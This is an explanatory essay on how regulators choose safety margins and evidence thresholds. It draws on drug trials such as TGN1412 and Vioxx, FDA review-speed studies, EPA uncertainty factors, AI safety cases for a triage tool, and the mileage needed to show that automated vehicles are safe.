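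The antibody also binds to CD28 in monkeys, so the developers considered monkeys a suitable guide to a safe human dose. According to *TGN1412*, an account of the trial, monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in tests that lasted four weeks. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, reports that the volunteers received a dose 500 times lower, which would be 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. (Adjusting for differences in body size, as drug developers often do, would make the margin somewhat smaller.)

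All six men developed a life-threatening cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases huge amounts of signaling molecules. They needed intensive care and all survived, but *Living in LALA land*, a history of antibody engineering, notes that some had permanent injuries.

The main explanation is that effector memory cells, an important group of T cells, carry CD28 differently in humans than in monkeys. The antibody therefore had a different kind of effect in people, not just a stronger one. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers probably also underestimated the role of receptors that bind to the antibody's other end. A small enough dose would presumably have been harmless, but the monkey studies could not show how small. The number that the developers divided by 500 was therefore a poor guide to the danger.

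The European Medicines Agency responded with new guidance in 2007. For high-risk biological drugs, developers now estimate the lowest dose that should have any effect at all in people, and they use tests on human tissue to help find it. They also give the drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. In London, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, all six men received the drug at the same time. (That review also equates their dose with the highest harmless monkey dose, which conflicts with the 500-fold reduction.)

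So the agency asked for evidence about human biology and for a cautious start, instead of simply enlarging the margin. This did not remove the danger, and the agency revised the guidance after a volunteer died in another early trial, in Rennes, France, in 2016.

### What fifty realistic uses can do

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, conceded that the worst-case bound was too conservative to be practical when it depended on prior belief alone. They then calculated how quickly the bound improves as the system operates.

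In their example, an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. Before any trial use, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1 in 95. After 10 uses without a failure it is about 1 in 1,170, and after 50 it is about 1 in 1,750. The chance falls this fast because a system that failed almost every time could not have got through 50 uses. The remaining risk is that the system fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to get through the trial.

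No matter how long the trial lasts, the bound never falls below the expert's original 1 in 2,000 unless the expert thought beforehand that the system might be perfect. The calculation also holds only if the uses represent normal operation and someone notices every failure.

Other researchers have studied what happens when such conditions are in doubt. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a case in which doubting that the tests are independent barely lowers an assessor's confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative bounds for an assessor who is unsure which types of failure have occurred. A regulator therefore doesn't have to assume that every doubt could make the whole test worthless.

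### When a second argument helps

Repeated trials aren't a safe way to find out whether a collider would destroy the Earth, so Ord and colleagues recommend using independent safety arguments for such cases. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the claimed probability of failure is also 1 in 10,000, adding the second argument lowers the worst-case total probability of failure from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 5,000.

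A 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black hole the machine made would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, it argued, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

These gains depend on the flaws being unrelated. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, applies a standard probability result to two safeguards. Unless someone shows that the safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail can be as high as the smaller of their individual chances. For the two arguments, that would be 1 percent, so the second might add no protection. If one in ten flaws in the first argument also ruined the second, the chance that both were flawed would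 be about 1 in 900.

In a 1993 trial of the antiviral drug fialuridine, five people died and two needed liver transplants. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that tests in several animal species had given no warning because a transporter found only in humans carries the drug into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. Testing more species without this transporter added less evidence of safety than it appeared to. Similarly, a second set of test cases for B, written by different doctors, would do much less to resolve the doubt about realism than following up what happened to actual patients.

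### Safety cases for AI

According to Bishop and colleagues, the plan for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s required its main protection system, which relied on software, to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. They reviewed the plant's whole safety case and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. Later testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence. The lower requirement let the engineers rely less on the software, whereas a stricter one would have widened the gap between the reliability they needed and what they could show.

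Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends a similar approach. It concludes that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to achieve the same reliability as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. Britain's nuclear industry justifies computer systems by arguing that the developers worked to a high standard and by citing independent checks. Adelard thinks AI weakens both arguments. Good practice in AI development is still unsettled, and following it would not remove faults as reliably as it does in ordinary software. The independent checks consist largely of testing, which can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Engineers often test ordinary software at its boundary values because its behavior between them is predictable, but an AI model can fail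 far from any obvious boundary.

Adelard also warns against relying on a model's own confidence score, since there is little evidence that it matches the chance of a correct answer. Running several AI systems side by side may not help much either, because they can share faulty training data or incomplete requirements.

The comparison with conventional software may be too demanding for a triage tool. The usual alternative is a nurse, and nobody can write a complete specification of a nurse's judgment. Adelard accepts that AI could be justified where it reduces risk overall, but wants developers to show that the whole system can tolerate the AI's failures or detect and recover from them. Conventional software could confine a model's outputs to a range that engineers know is safe. A triage service could have a fixed rule that sends anyone who reports trouble breathing to a nurse, whatever B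 recommends. The rule would protect those patients even if nobody learned why B makes mistakes about asthma, much as Hansson's lifeboats work whatever is wrong with the hull.

Developers would still need evidence that such a safeguard works. *R-BED* proposes running the same tests with the safeguard on and off. In its hypothetical example, 12 of 40 runs fail without the safeguard and 1 of 80 fails with it, so the failure rate appears to fall by 96 percent. Comparing the least favorable statistical bounds gives a reduction of only 59 percent.

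Researchers have also proposed ways to examine the safety case itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, propose that reviewers check its logic, estimate probabilities, look for counterarguments and consider the remaining risks. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that a good safety case can let people know that a system is safe, but that this knowledge is always fallible.

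York researchers have since looked for ways to bring AI closer to the standard of conventional systems. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose combining several extensions to existing methods, which they say "may go some way" toward closing the gaps. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy was also a partner in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing*, a project in which experts discussed four examples of AI from the nuclear industry. ONR (2026) published the findings in May and stressed that they were not a formal regulatory position. None of this work yet gives regulators an agreed number for how much confidence an AI safety case deserves.

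### Which doubts a stricter bar can cover

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the economist Sheila Dow's ranking of uncertainty. The first two levels roughly match variability and sampling uncertainty, and the third is close to model uncertainty. At the fourth, people don't understand the system well enough to give reliable numbers. A larger margin can cover the first two levels, but it can cover the third only if the regulator can bound how wrong the evidence might be.

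Suppose a regulator is 90 percent confident that a triage tool's test represents real patients, and the test was large enough to remove nearly all sampling uncertainty. The table gives the expected number of serious errors per 1,000 uses under two assumptions about what happens if the test is unrepresentative.

| Error rate on the test | If real patients triple the error rate | If real patients raise it to 20 per 1,000, whatever the test result |
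|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Under the first assumption, halving the measured rate halves the expected harm, so a stricter threshold works well. Under the second, even a perfect test result leaves the expected harm at 2 per 1,000, twice the permitted rate. The regulator could instead keep the measured rate at 0.5 per 1,000 and ask for better evidence that the test is realistic. The tool would come under the limit once the regulator was about 97.4 percent confident that the test is realistic.

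A trial with 100 real patients could be enough. A tool that makes 20 serious errors per 1,000 uses would have only a 13 percent chance of being used on 100 patients without one. A trial with no serious errors would therefore raise the regulator's confidence from 90 to about 98.5 percent and lower the expected rate of serious errors to 0.8 per 1,000. A regulator who wanted the usual 95 percent bound from real patients alone would still need about 3,000 error-free uses.

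The short trial works because the suspected problem is common. It would almost certainly miss a rare problem, so for rare harms the regulator needs either evidence about how the failure could happen or a safeguard that limits the damage when it does.

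## What a bar set too high costs in medicine and chemical regulation

Better evidence takes time to collect, and patients go without the product while they wait. Suppose a nurse phone line takes a million calls a year and makes 1 serious error per 1,000. If System B's true rate is 0.5 per 1,000, each year of further testing leads to 500 serious errors that B would have avoided. If its true rate is 2 per 1,000, each year of using B adds 1,000 serious errors. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have tried to measure both the harm from delaying good medicines and the harm from approving bad ones.

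### The drugs that never arrived

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug works before they sell it. Before that, they had to show only that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 through 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 through 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed most of the decline to the law.

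Patients were worse off only if the missing drugs would have worked. Doctors tend to stop prescribing a drug that disappoints them, and Peltzman found little sign that they had dropped the new drugs of the 1950s faster than those of the 1960s. He concluded that the law had kept out good and bad drugs in about equal proportion. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, he put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

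Peltzman studied an actual increase in the evidence a regulator requires, which is rare. But he had only one country and one date to work with, and other things changed at about the same time. The law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Companies would probably have become more careful after that even without a new law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same years, though the decline was smaller than in the United States, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the American law's effect.

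The dollar figure is weaker than the count of drugs. Peltzman inferred a drug's value from what people were willing to buy, and Congress had passed the law because it doubted that doctors could tell which drugs worked. Eight years of data are also unlikely to include a disaster that the law prevented. (Thalidomide itself is awkward evidence for either side, since an FDA reviewer kept it off the American market under the old law.)

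### Faster reviews after 1992

By the late 1980s the FDA was taking more than two and a half years to review a typical new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on 90 percent of applications within six months for the most promising drugs and within 12 months, later 10, for the rest. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, found that the average approval time fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the drop to the fee law.

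*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), by Tomas Philipson and three co-authors, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the law saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. Under worst-case assumptions, those drugs cost at most about 56,000 years of life. A later summary by Philipson and Sun puts the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest estimate of the gain is only slightly above the highest estimate of the cost.

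Philipson and his co-authors estimated the economic value of selling the drugs earlier, then converted the dollars into life-years gained, at a rate that works out to about $100,000 per year. They did not follow patients to count the life-years directly. If insurers paid for drugs that did little good, the method counts that spending as a health benefit. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that had serious side effects but stayed on the market.

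The 1992 law also did not lower the standard of proof. More reviewers assessed the same kind of evidence sooner, so the study measures the benefit of faster review more than the effect of a weaker standard. Lowering the standard would give patients earlier access too, but regulators would also approve some drugs that they would have refused under the old one.

Regulators can avoid some delay whatever standard of evidence they set. Since 2012, under a program called Breakthrough Therapy Designation, senior FDA staff have given companies extra advice on trial design when early results suggest that a drug is a large improvement. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that the program shortened clinical development by 23 percent without affecting the drugs' later safety record. According to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety*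 (2025), the program saved time in the late stages of development, and inexperienced companies saved the most time in the final stage. A regulator could offer B's maker similar help designing a test before arguing about how strict the test should be.

### Six months of vaccination

Delay does the most harm when a disease is spreading quickly. Alison Galvani, Seyed Moghadas and Eric Schneider (2021), in *Deaths and Hospitalizations Averted by Rapid U.S. Vaccination Rollout*, simulated the American COVID-19 epidemic through the end of June 2021. They estimated that about 279,000 more people would have died without vaccines, and that vaccinating at half the actual pace would have led to about 121,000 more deaths and more than 450,000 more hospitalizations.

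These figures come from a model of how the virus spreads, and people might have behaved more cautiously if vaccines had been scarcer. The researchers varied the pace of vaccination, not the date of approval, so the results do not measure the harm from a stricter trial, but they suggest how large it could have been. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, calls the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval "unprecedented", partly because the vaccines changed the course of the whole economy. Mulligan adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unapproved ones that may be unsafe, a harm that most analyses of the FDA leave out.

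The first two vaccines reached the public quickly after trials with more than 30,000 participants each, far more than the 1,500 people the FDA generally recommends for a long-term drug. Fast approval therefore does not have to rest on limited evidence when governments will pay for large trials.

### Did speed make drugs less safe?

Faster reviews could have let more unsafe drugs through. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the fee law. Of the drugs approved after the law, 26.7% later received a new black-box warning (the most serious kind the FDA puts on a drug's label) or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. The difference could reflect faster reviews, but the FDA may also have become better at finding side effects or quicker to add warnings.

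AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* describes economist Mary Olson's analysis of review times for 310 drugs approved from 1990 through 2001. A review that was 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reports of serious reactions in the drug's first two years and 11 percent more reports of deaths. The drugs averaged 57 reported deaths each, so 11 percent is about six more per drug. Doctors and patients file these reports voluntarily, so many reactions go unreported, and the drug did not necessarily cause the ones they do report.

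In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports for drugs introduced from 1992 through 2002. They found no link between review time and serious reactions after adjusting for how novel each drug was and how long patients abroad had been taking it before it reached the United States. Novel drugs and drugs with less history abroad had more reports of serious reactions.

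The second adjustment may hide part of the effect of review speed. If the FDA finishes a review 10 months sooner, a drug already on sale in Europe has been used there for 10 fewer months when Americans start taking it. Comparing only drugs with equal foreign records removes this effect. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* also reports fewer risks after approval for drugs with more foreign experience. A country that waits gets some of its safety evidence from patients in countries that did not wait, which is impossible if every country waits.

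### Approvals at the deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter looked for cases in which FDA reviewers had hurried. The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers in his first study, published in 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes the corrected version, in which 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a boxed warning or a withdrawal), compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. Those are about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings and said that the FDA's own records had missed others.

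*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) followed with a more detailed analysis, which showed that deadlines changed when the agency approved drugs. Under the six-month deadline, a promising drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before the law. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers under pressure cut short their discussions with outside advisers and their work on labels.

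In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli rejected this, arguing that the analysis contained clear errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting the data and making more adjustments, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Later research gives Carpenter some support. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covers 222 products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Products approved near a deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, which is hard to explain if speed itself is the danger. Reviewers may make mistakes when they rush to meet a deadline. Or simple drugs may pass early while difficult ones take all the available time, in which case the deadline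 drugs would have had more problems under any schedule.

Approval dates offer a better test, since the end of December has nothing to do with how hard a drug is to review. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 percent of them, more than twice the average of any other month, and approvals also bunched at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening events and deaths. They found no sign that the December drugs were more complex, or that companies had timed their applications to benefit from a hasty review.

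Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated that rushed reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but acknowledged that they could not observe how many patients the same drugs had helped. If regulators are generally too strict, rushed reviews could do good by bringing their decisions closer to the right standard, though a December rush would be an arbitrary way to correct excessive strictness.

All these comparisons bear on how carefully reviewers read a file, and much less on how much evidence it should contain. They are a reason to give reviewers enough time or to spread out the deadlines. A regulator that raised the performance bar instead would be asking companies to make up for a problem in its own office.

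### Would a higher bar have stopped Vioxx?

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because of the danger to patients' hearts. Berman (2021) cites a press report of an FDA estimate that linked the drug to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths.

The trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal compared the drug with a placebo. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, and patients on the placebo had 0.78. At those rates, a trial with equal groups needs about 99 events to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would take roughly 8,700 patient-years, or about 2,900 people taking part for three years. A six-month trial of 1,500 people would have only about nine events and about a 16 percent chance of detecting the difference.

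A longer trial before approval would therefore probably have revealed the danger. Waiting would have done relatively little harm, because people with arthritis already had other painkillers, though some of those are harder on the stomach. Delaying a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment would do much more harm, and the calculations of the best error rate for each disease reflect that difference. A stricter threshold on the original trials would have helped much less than a longer trial, since Vioxx did relieve pain and the original trials were too short to show its effect on the heart.

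Much of the harm also came after the warning signs. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, another painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The journal's editors later found that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Vioxx was not withdrawn until almost four years after the article was published, so a regulator that acted faster on new evidence could have prevented many of the injuries without changing its standard for approval.

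### Which mistake gets an official into trouble

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the FDA has an incentive to delay approving drugs. When a drug kills people, reporters can find the victims and name the agency that approved it, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are "buried in an invisible graveyard". Grabowski and Wang describe the same imbalance in terms of a regulator's professional reputation. In *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016) argue that fear of blame has led the agency to demand ever larger trials to try to predict how long patients will live. They think it should ask only whether the drug is safe and acts on the disease.

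Tabarrok also argues that a false approval can come to light because doctors keep learning about an approved drug, while research on a rejected drug usually ends. This is a good argument for approving drugs somewhat earlier, but correction can be very slow. The Hospitalist reports that half of all boxed warnings on drugs approved from 1975 through 2009 came after the drug had been on sale for 12 years.

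Other pressures push the FDA toward approval. Patients harmed by delays became highly visible in the 1980s, when AIDS activists protested until the agency created faster routes to approval for drugs against deadly diseases. Accelerated approval followed in 1992. That year the fee law also made the agency partly dependent on money from the companies it regulates, and by 2008 their fees paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. Olson credits the fee program with a 50 percent increase in the speed of review.

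A missed deadline is also easy to see, and it can cost the agency money right away. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the damage from a poor decision appears years later, if anyone measures it. Cohen and colleagues add that people compare regulators by how many drugs they approve, and that both companies and patient groups usually lobby for approval.

So regulators may not lean toward refusal in every case. They probably lean that way most when the people who would benefit don't know that they would, and least when patients have organized around a disease or a company has a lot of money at stake. A triage tool could involve both unaware beneficiaries and a company with a lot at stake, because people don't know that they will need correct advice about chest pain next year, while the tool's maker knows how much approval is worth.

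### Dividing by 10, and then by 10 again

Chemical regulators build their safety margins from separate factors. Toxicologists usually start with the highest dose that caused no harm in an animal study and divide it by a factor for each reason the dose might be unsafe for people. The table shows the factors the EPA, the US environmental regulator, typically uses.

| Reason for dividing | Usual factor | What more evidence can do |
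|---|---|---|
| People may be more sensitive than the test animals | 10 | Human data can replace the guess |
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 | Studies can measure the differences but not remove them |
| The animal study was short | up to 10 | A longer study removes the factor |
| Even the lowest dose tested caused harm | up to 10 | A study at lower doses removes the factor |
| Some kinds of study are missing | up to 10 | Doing the studies removes the factor |

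If the harmless dose in animals is 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the first two safety factors divide it by 100, which gives a limit of 0.3 for people. Two serious gaps in the evidence could lower that to 0.003. The limit can therefore be 100 times stricter because testing is incomplete, and the chemical's maker can get it loosened by paying for the missing studies.

The EPA limits how large the total factor can get. A 2002 review by agency scientists recommended a maximum of 3,000, and advised against setting an exposure limit at all when four or more of the factors would have to be a full 10, because they thought the evidence was then too weak for any margin to make up for.

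Congress wrote a margin of this kind into law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. For pesticides in food, the EPA must apply an extra factor of 10 to protect infants and children, because they may be more sensitive and the data on them may be incomplete. The agency can use a different factor only if reliable data show that it will be safe for children. Supporters of a higher bar for new AI systems want the same arrangement, in which the stricter limit is the default and relaxing it requires evidence. The EPA treats the children's factor as overlapping with the one for missing studies, to avoid counting the same gap in the data twice.

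### How three cautious guesses multiply

A safety factor of 10 may be sensible for one uncertainty, but multiplying several such factors can make the combined margin too large. Suppose there are three independent uncertainties, and the correction needed for each follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 (no correction) and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10. A regulator who applies a factor of 10 for each divides the dose by 1,000.

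It takes bad luck on all three at once to need a factor that large. The logarithms of the factors add up, and the standard deviation of a sum of n independent and equally uncertain terms grows with √n, not with n. The 95th percentile of the combined factor is therefore

10^√n

which is 54 when n is 3. The chance that the right factor exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 460, so the regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence has actually obtained 99.8 percent.

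| Number of doubts | Factor from multiplying 10s | Factor that gives 95% confidence | Average of the right factor | Chance that the multiplied factor is too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 7 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 19 | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 | 134 | 1 in 8,500 |

The calculation assumes that the three doubts are independent. If they always went wrong together, a combined factor of 1,000 would be exactly right. It also assumes that each factor of 10 is a true 95th percentile, and sometimes 10 is far too small. In the London antibody trial, for example, volunteers became critically ill at one 500th of the dose that monkeys had tolerated.

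The same problem could affect System B, whose upper bound is 4.7 times its measured error rate. Suppose the regulator's best guess is that the rate would be the same in real patients, but its cautious 95th-percentile figure is triple the rate. Multiplying the two factors gives about 14, for an error rate of 7.1 per 1,000. Combining them as in the table, and treating the sampling uncertainty as roughly lognormal, gives a factor of about 6.7 and a rate of 3.4 per 1,000. System B would fail either way, but a better-tested tool could fail the first calculation and pass the second.

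### Nichols and Zeckhauser against Finkel

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser attacked this kind of compounding in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), mainly because it distorts comparisons between risks. Every risk estimate contains a different and usually unstated amount of caution, with the most where scientists know least. An agency that ranks hazards by such estimates will spend its money on the least understood ones, which may not be the largest. It may also push companies to replace a poorly studied chemical with a familiar one that does more harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report expected values and leave any extra caution to the officials who decide.

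Suppose an agency can afford to eliminate only one of two pollutants. The first has been studied for decades. The best estimate is that it kills 10 people a year, and the cautious estimate, at the 95th percentile, is 15. The second is new, with a best estimate of 2 deaths a year and a cautious estimate of 100. An agency that compares cautious estimates will eliminate the second pollutant and, if the best estimates are right, save eight fewer lives a year than if it had eliminated the first.

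Adam Finkel replied in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that critics had not shown the final estimates to be too high, because standard methods also contain errors that understate risk. They may ignore unusually susceptible people or the combined effect of several chemicals, and they often treat unstudied chemicals as harmless. A few cautious assumptions may merely offset these omissions. Finkel also thought that choosing the average over a higher percentile is itself a value judgment, since it treats underestimating a risk as no worse than overestimating it.

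He points out that when uncertainty is lopsided, the average can be far above the best guess. If the best estimates for the two pollutants are medians and the uncertainty is lognormal, the first kills 10.3 people a year on average and the second kills 34. An agency that followed Nichols and Zeckhauser's own advice to use expected values would then eliminate the second pollutant, just as the cautious agency did.

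But about three-quarters of that average of 34 comes from the worst 5 percent of possibilities, where the evidence is weakest and the choice of a lognormal curve matters most. If a further study ruled out anything above 20 deaths a year, the second pollutant's average would fall to about 3, and the agency should spend its money on the first pollutant. That study would not have to measure the death rate precisely, so it could be much cheaper than the research needed to replace every cautious factor with a number.

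## Automated driving: how much safer than people, and on how much evidence

Like the EPA, the engineer Philip Koopman uses factors of 10 to set a safety margin. He argues that makers of automated vehicles should aim for about 10 times the safety of human drivers, and perhaps 100 times while safety predictions are still unreliable. Few other uses of AI have such good data on what a margin like this would require. Researchers have calculated how many miles a vehicle must drive to prove that it is safer than people, and have simulated how many people would die while regulators waited for a nearly perfect one.

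### What each factor of 10 covers

Koopman wants designers to aim for a vehicle they expect to be 100 times safer than human drivers, knowing that they could be badly wrong, but he does not want regulators to demand a guarantee of that margin. Errors in the prediction, along with chance variation in how often the vehicles meet dangerous conditions, could easily reduce the margin to 10 times safer.

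He wants the remaining factor of 10 mostly because of how people react to crashes. Drivers tend to overrate their own skill, so a vehicle that matches the average driver will seem to them to drive worse than they do. News outlets give a crash more coverage when a computer was driving. Courts usually blame a human crash on one person's mistake, but an automated vehicle's crash may point to a defect in the whole fleet, and the company has far more money to lose than a driver does. A company could also be unlucky and have its first serious crash early.

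Weak evidence justifies only the factor for prediction errors, which should shrink as the vehicles accumulate miles. A margin for public reaction might not shrink, because newspapers and juries may keep treating automated vehicles' crashes differently from human drivers'. A regulator also has less reason than a company to insist on that margin, since lawsuits and brand damage are mainly the company's problem. But the regulator does have reason to account for distrust that keeps people out of safer cars.

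The human baseline is uncertain too. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about 5 between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. A vehicle that kept to the safest roads could therefore look much better than the average driver without being any more skillful. Requiring vehicles to be safer by a factor of 10 or more would make such differences less important, but it could also exclude vehicles that are safer than people. The paper also cites a 2018 study of public attitudes, according to which people might tolerate vehicles 4 to 5 times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were 100 times as safe.

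### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to prove that it was no deadlier than people. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that automated cars have at most 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles would require about 275 million miles of driving without a fatality. The rule of three gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

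That calculation assumes a perfect record. A fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving a 20 percent improvement, and 215 billion miles for a 5 percent improvement. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before selling vehicles. They recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

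By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that seemed out of reach ten years earlier. The total through March was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet added roughly 4 million miles a week from April through June.

Even at that pace, small improvements would take too long to prove. Showing that a fleet has 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles, or around 250 years, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A fleet that was truly 10 times safer could pass the same 95 percent test after about 435 million miles if it had no more than one death, and it would have a 92 percent chance of meeting that limit. A large real margin is therefore useful even to a regulator who wants only parity, because it makes parity feasible to prove.

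### Deploy at 10 percent better, or wait?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, simulated how waiting to introduce automated vehicles would affect road deaths. They ran 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopted the vehicles, how quickly the vehicles improved, how much people drove, and how safe ordinary cars became. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

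| | Sale allowed at 10 percent safer than people | Sale allowed only when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Years until the vehicles drive 80 percent of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Year they become nearly perfect (about 90 percent safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the long run, early introduction saved more lives in every scenario, and in the short run it did so in most of them. The result also held against a less demanding policy of waiting until the vehicles were 75 percent safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the research.)

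Very little of the benefit comes from the first vehicles being 10 percent safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated vehicles had driven 5 percent of the miles that year, a death rate 10 percent lower than that of human drivers would have meant about 185 fewer deaths, and a rate 10 percent higher would have meant about 185 more. Most of the 520,000 extra lives would be saved decades later, because vehicles introduced early spread sooner and improve with more miles on the road.

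The size of the benefit therefore depends on how much faster vehicles improve once the public is using them. Developers can also learn from simulation and from test cars with safety drivers, which would narrow the gap between the two policies. The benefit depends even more on the 20-year wait. A regulator who asked for twice the safety of human drivers might delay the vehicles by only two or three years, and the 520,000 figure is a poor guide to the harm from such a short delay.

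Kalra raised the possibility that a crash could turn the public against the whole technology and "grind the industry to a halt". She thought the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. By a rough calculation from the two scenarios, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above 47 percent. This assumes that a backlash would stop automated driving permanently and could happen only after an early introduction.

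Experience so far suggests a backlash can be less sweeping than that. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis, but Waymo kept expanding. One case is not enough to predict what would follow a crash that killed several people, especially now that robotaxis are more widely used.

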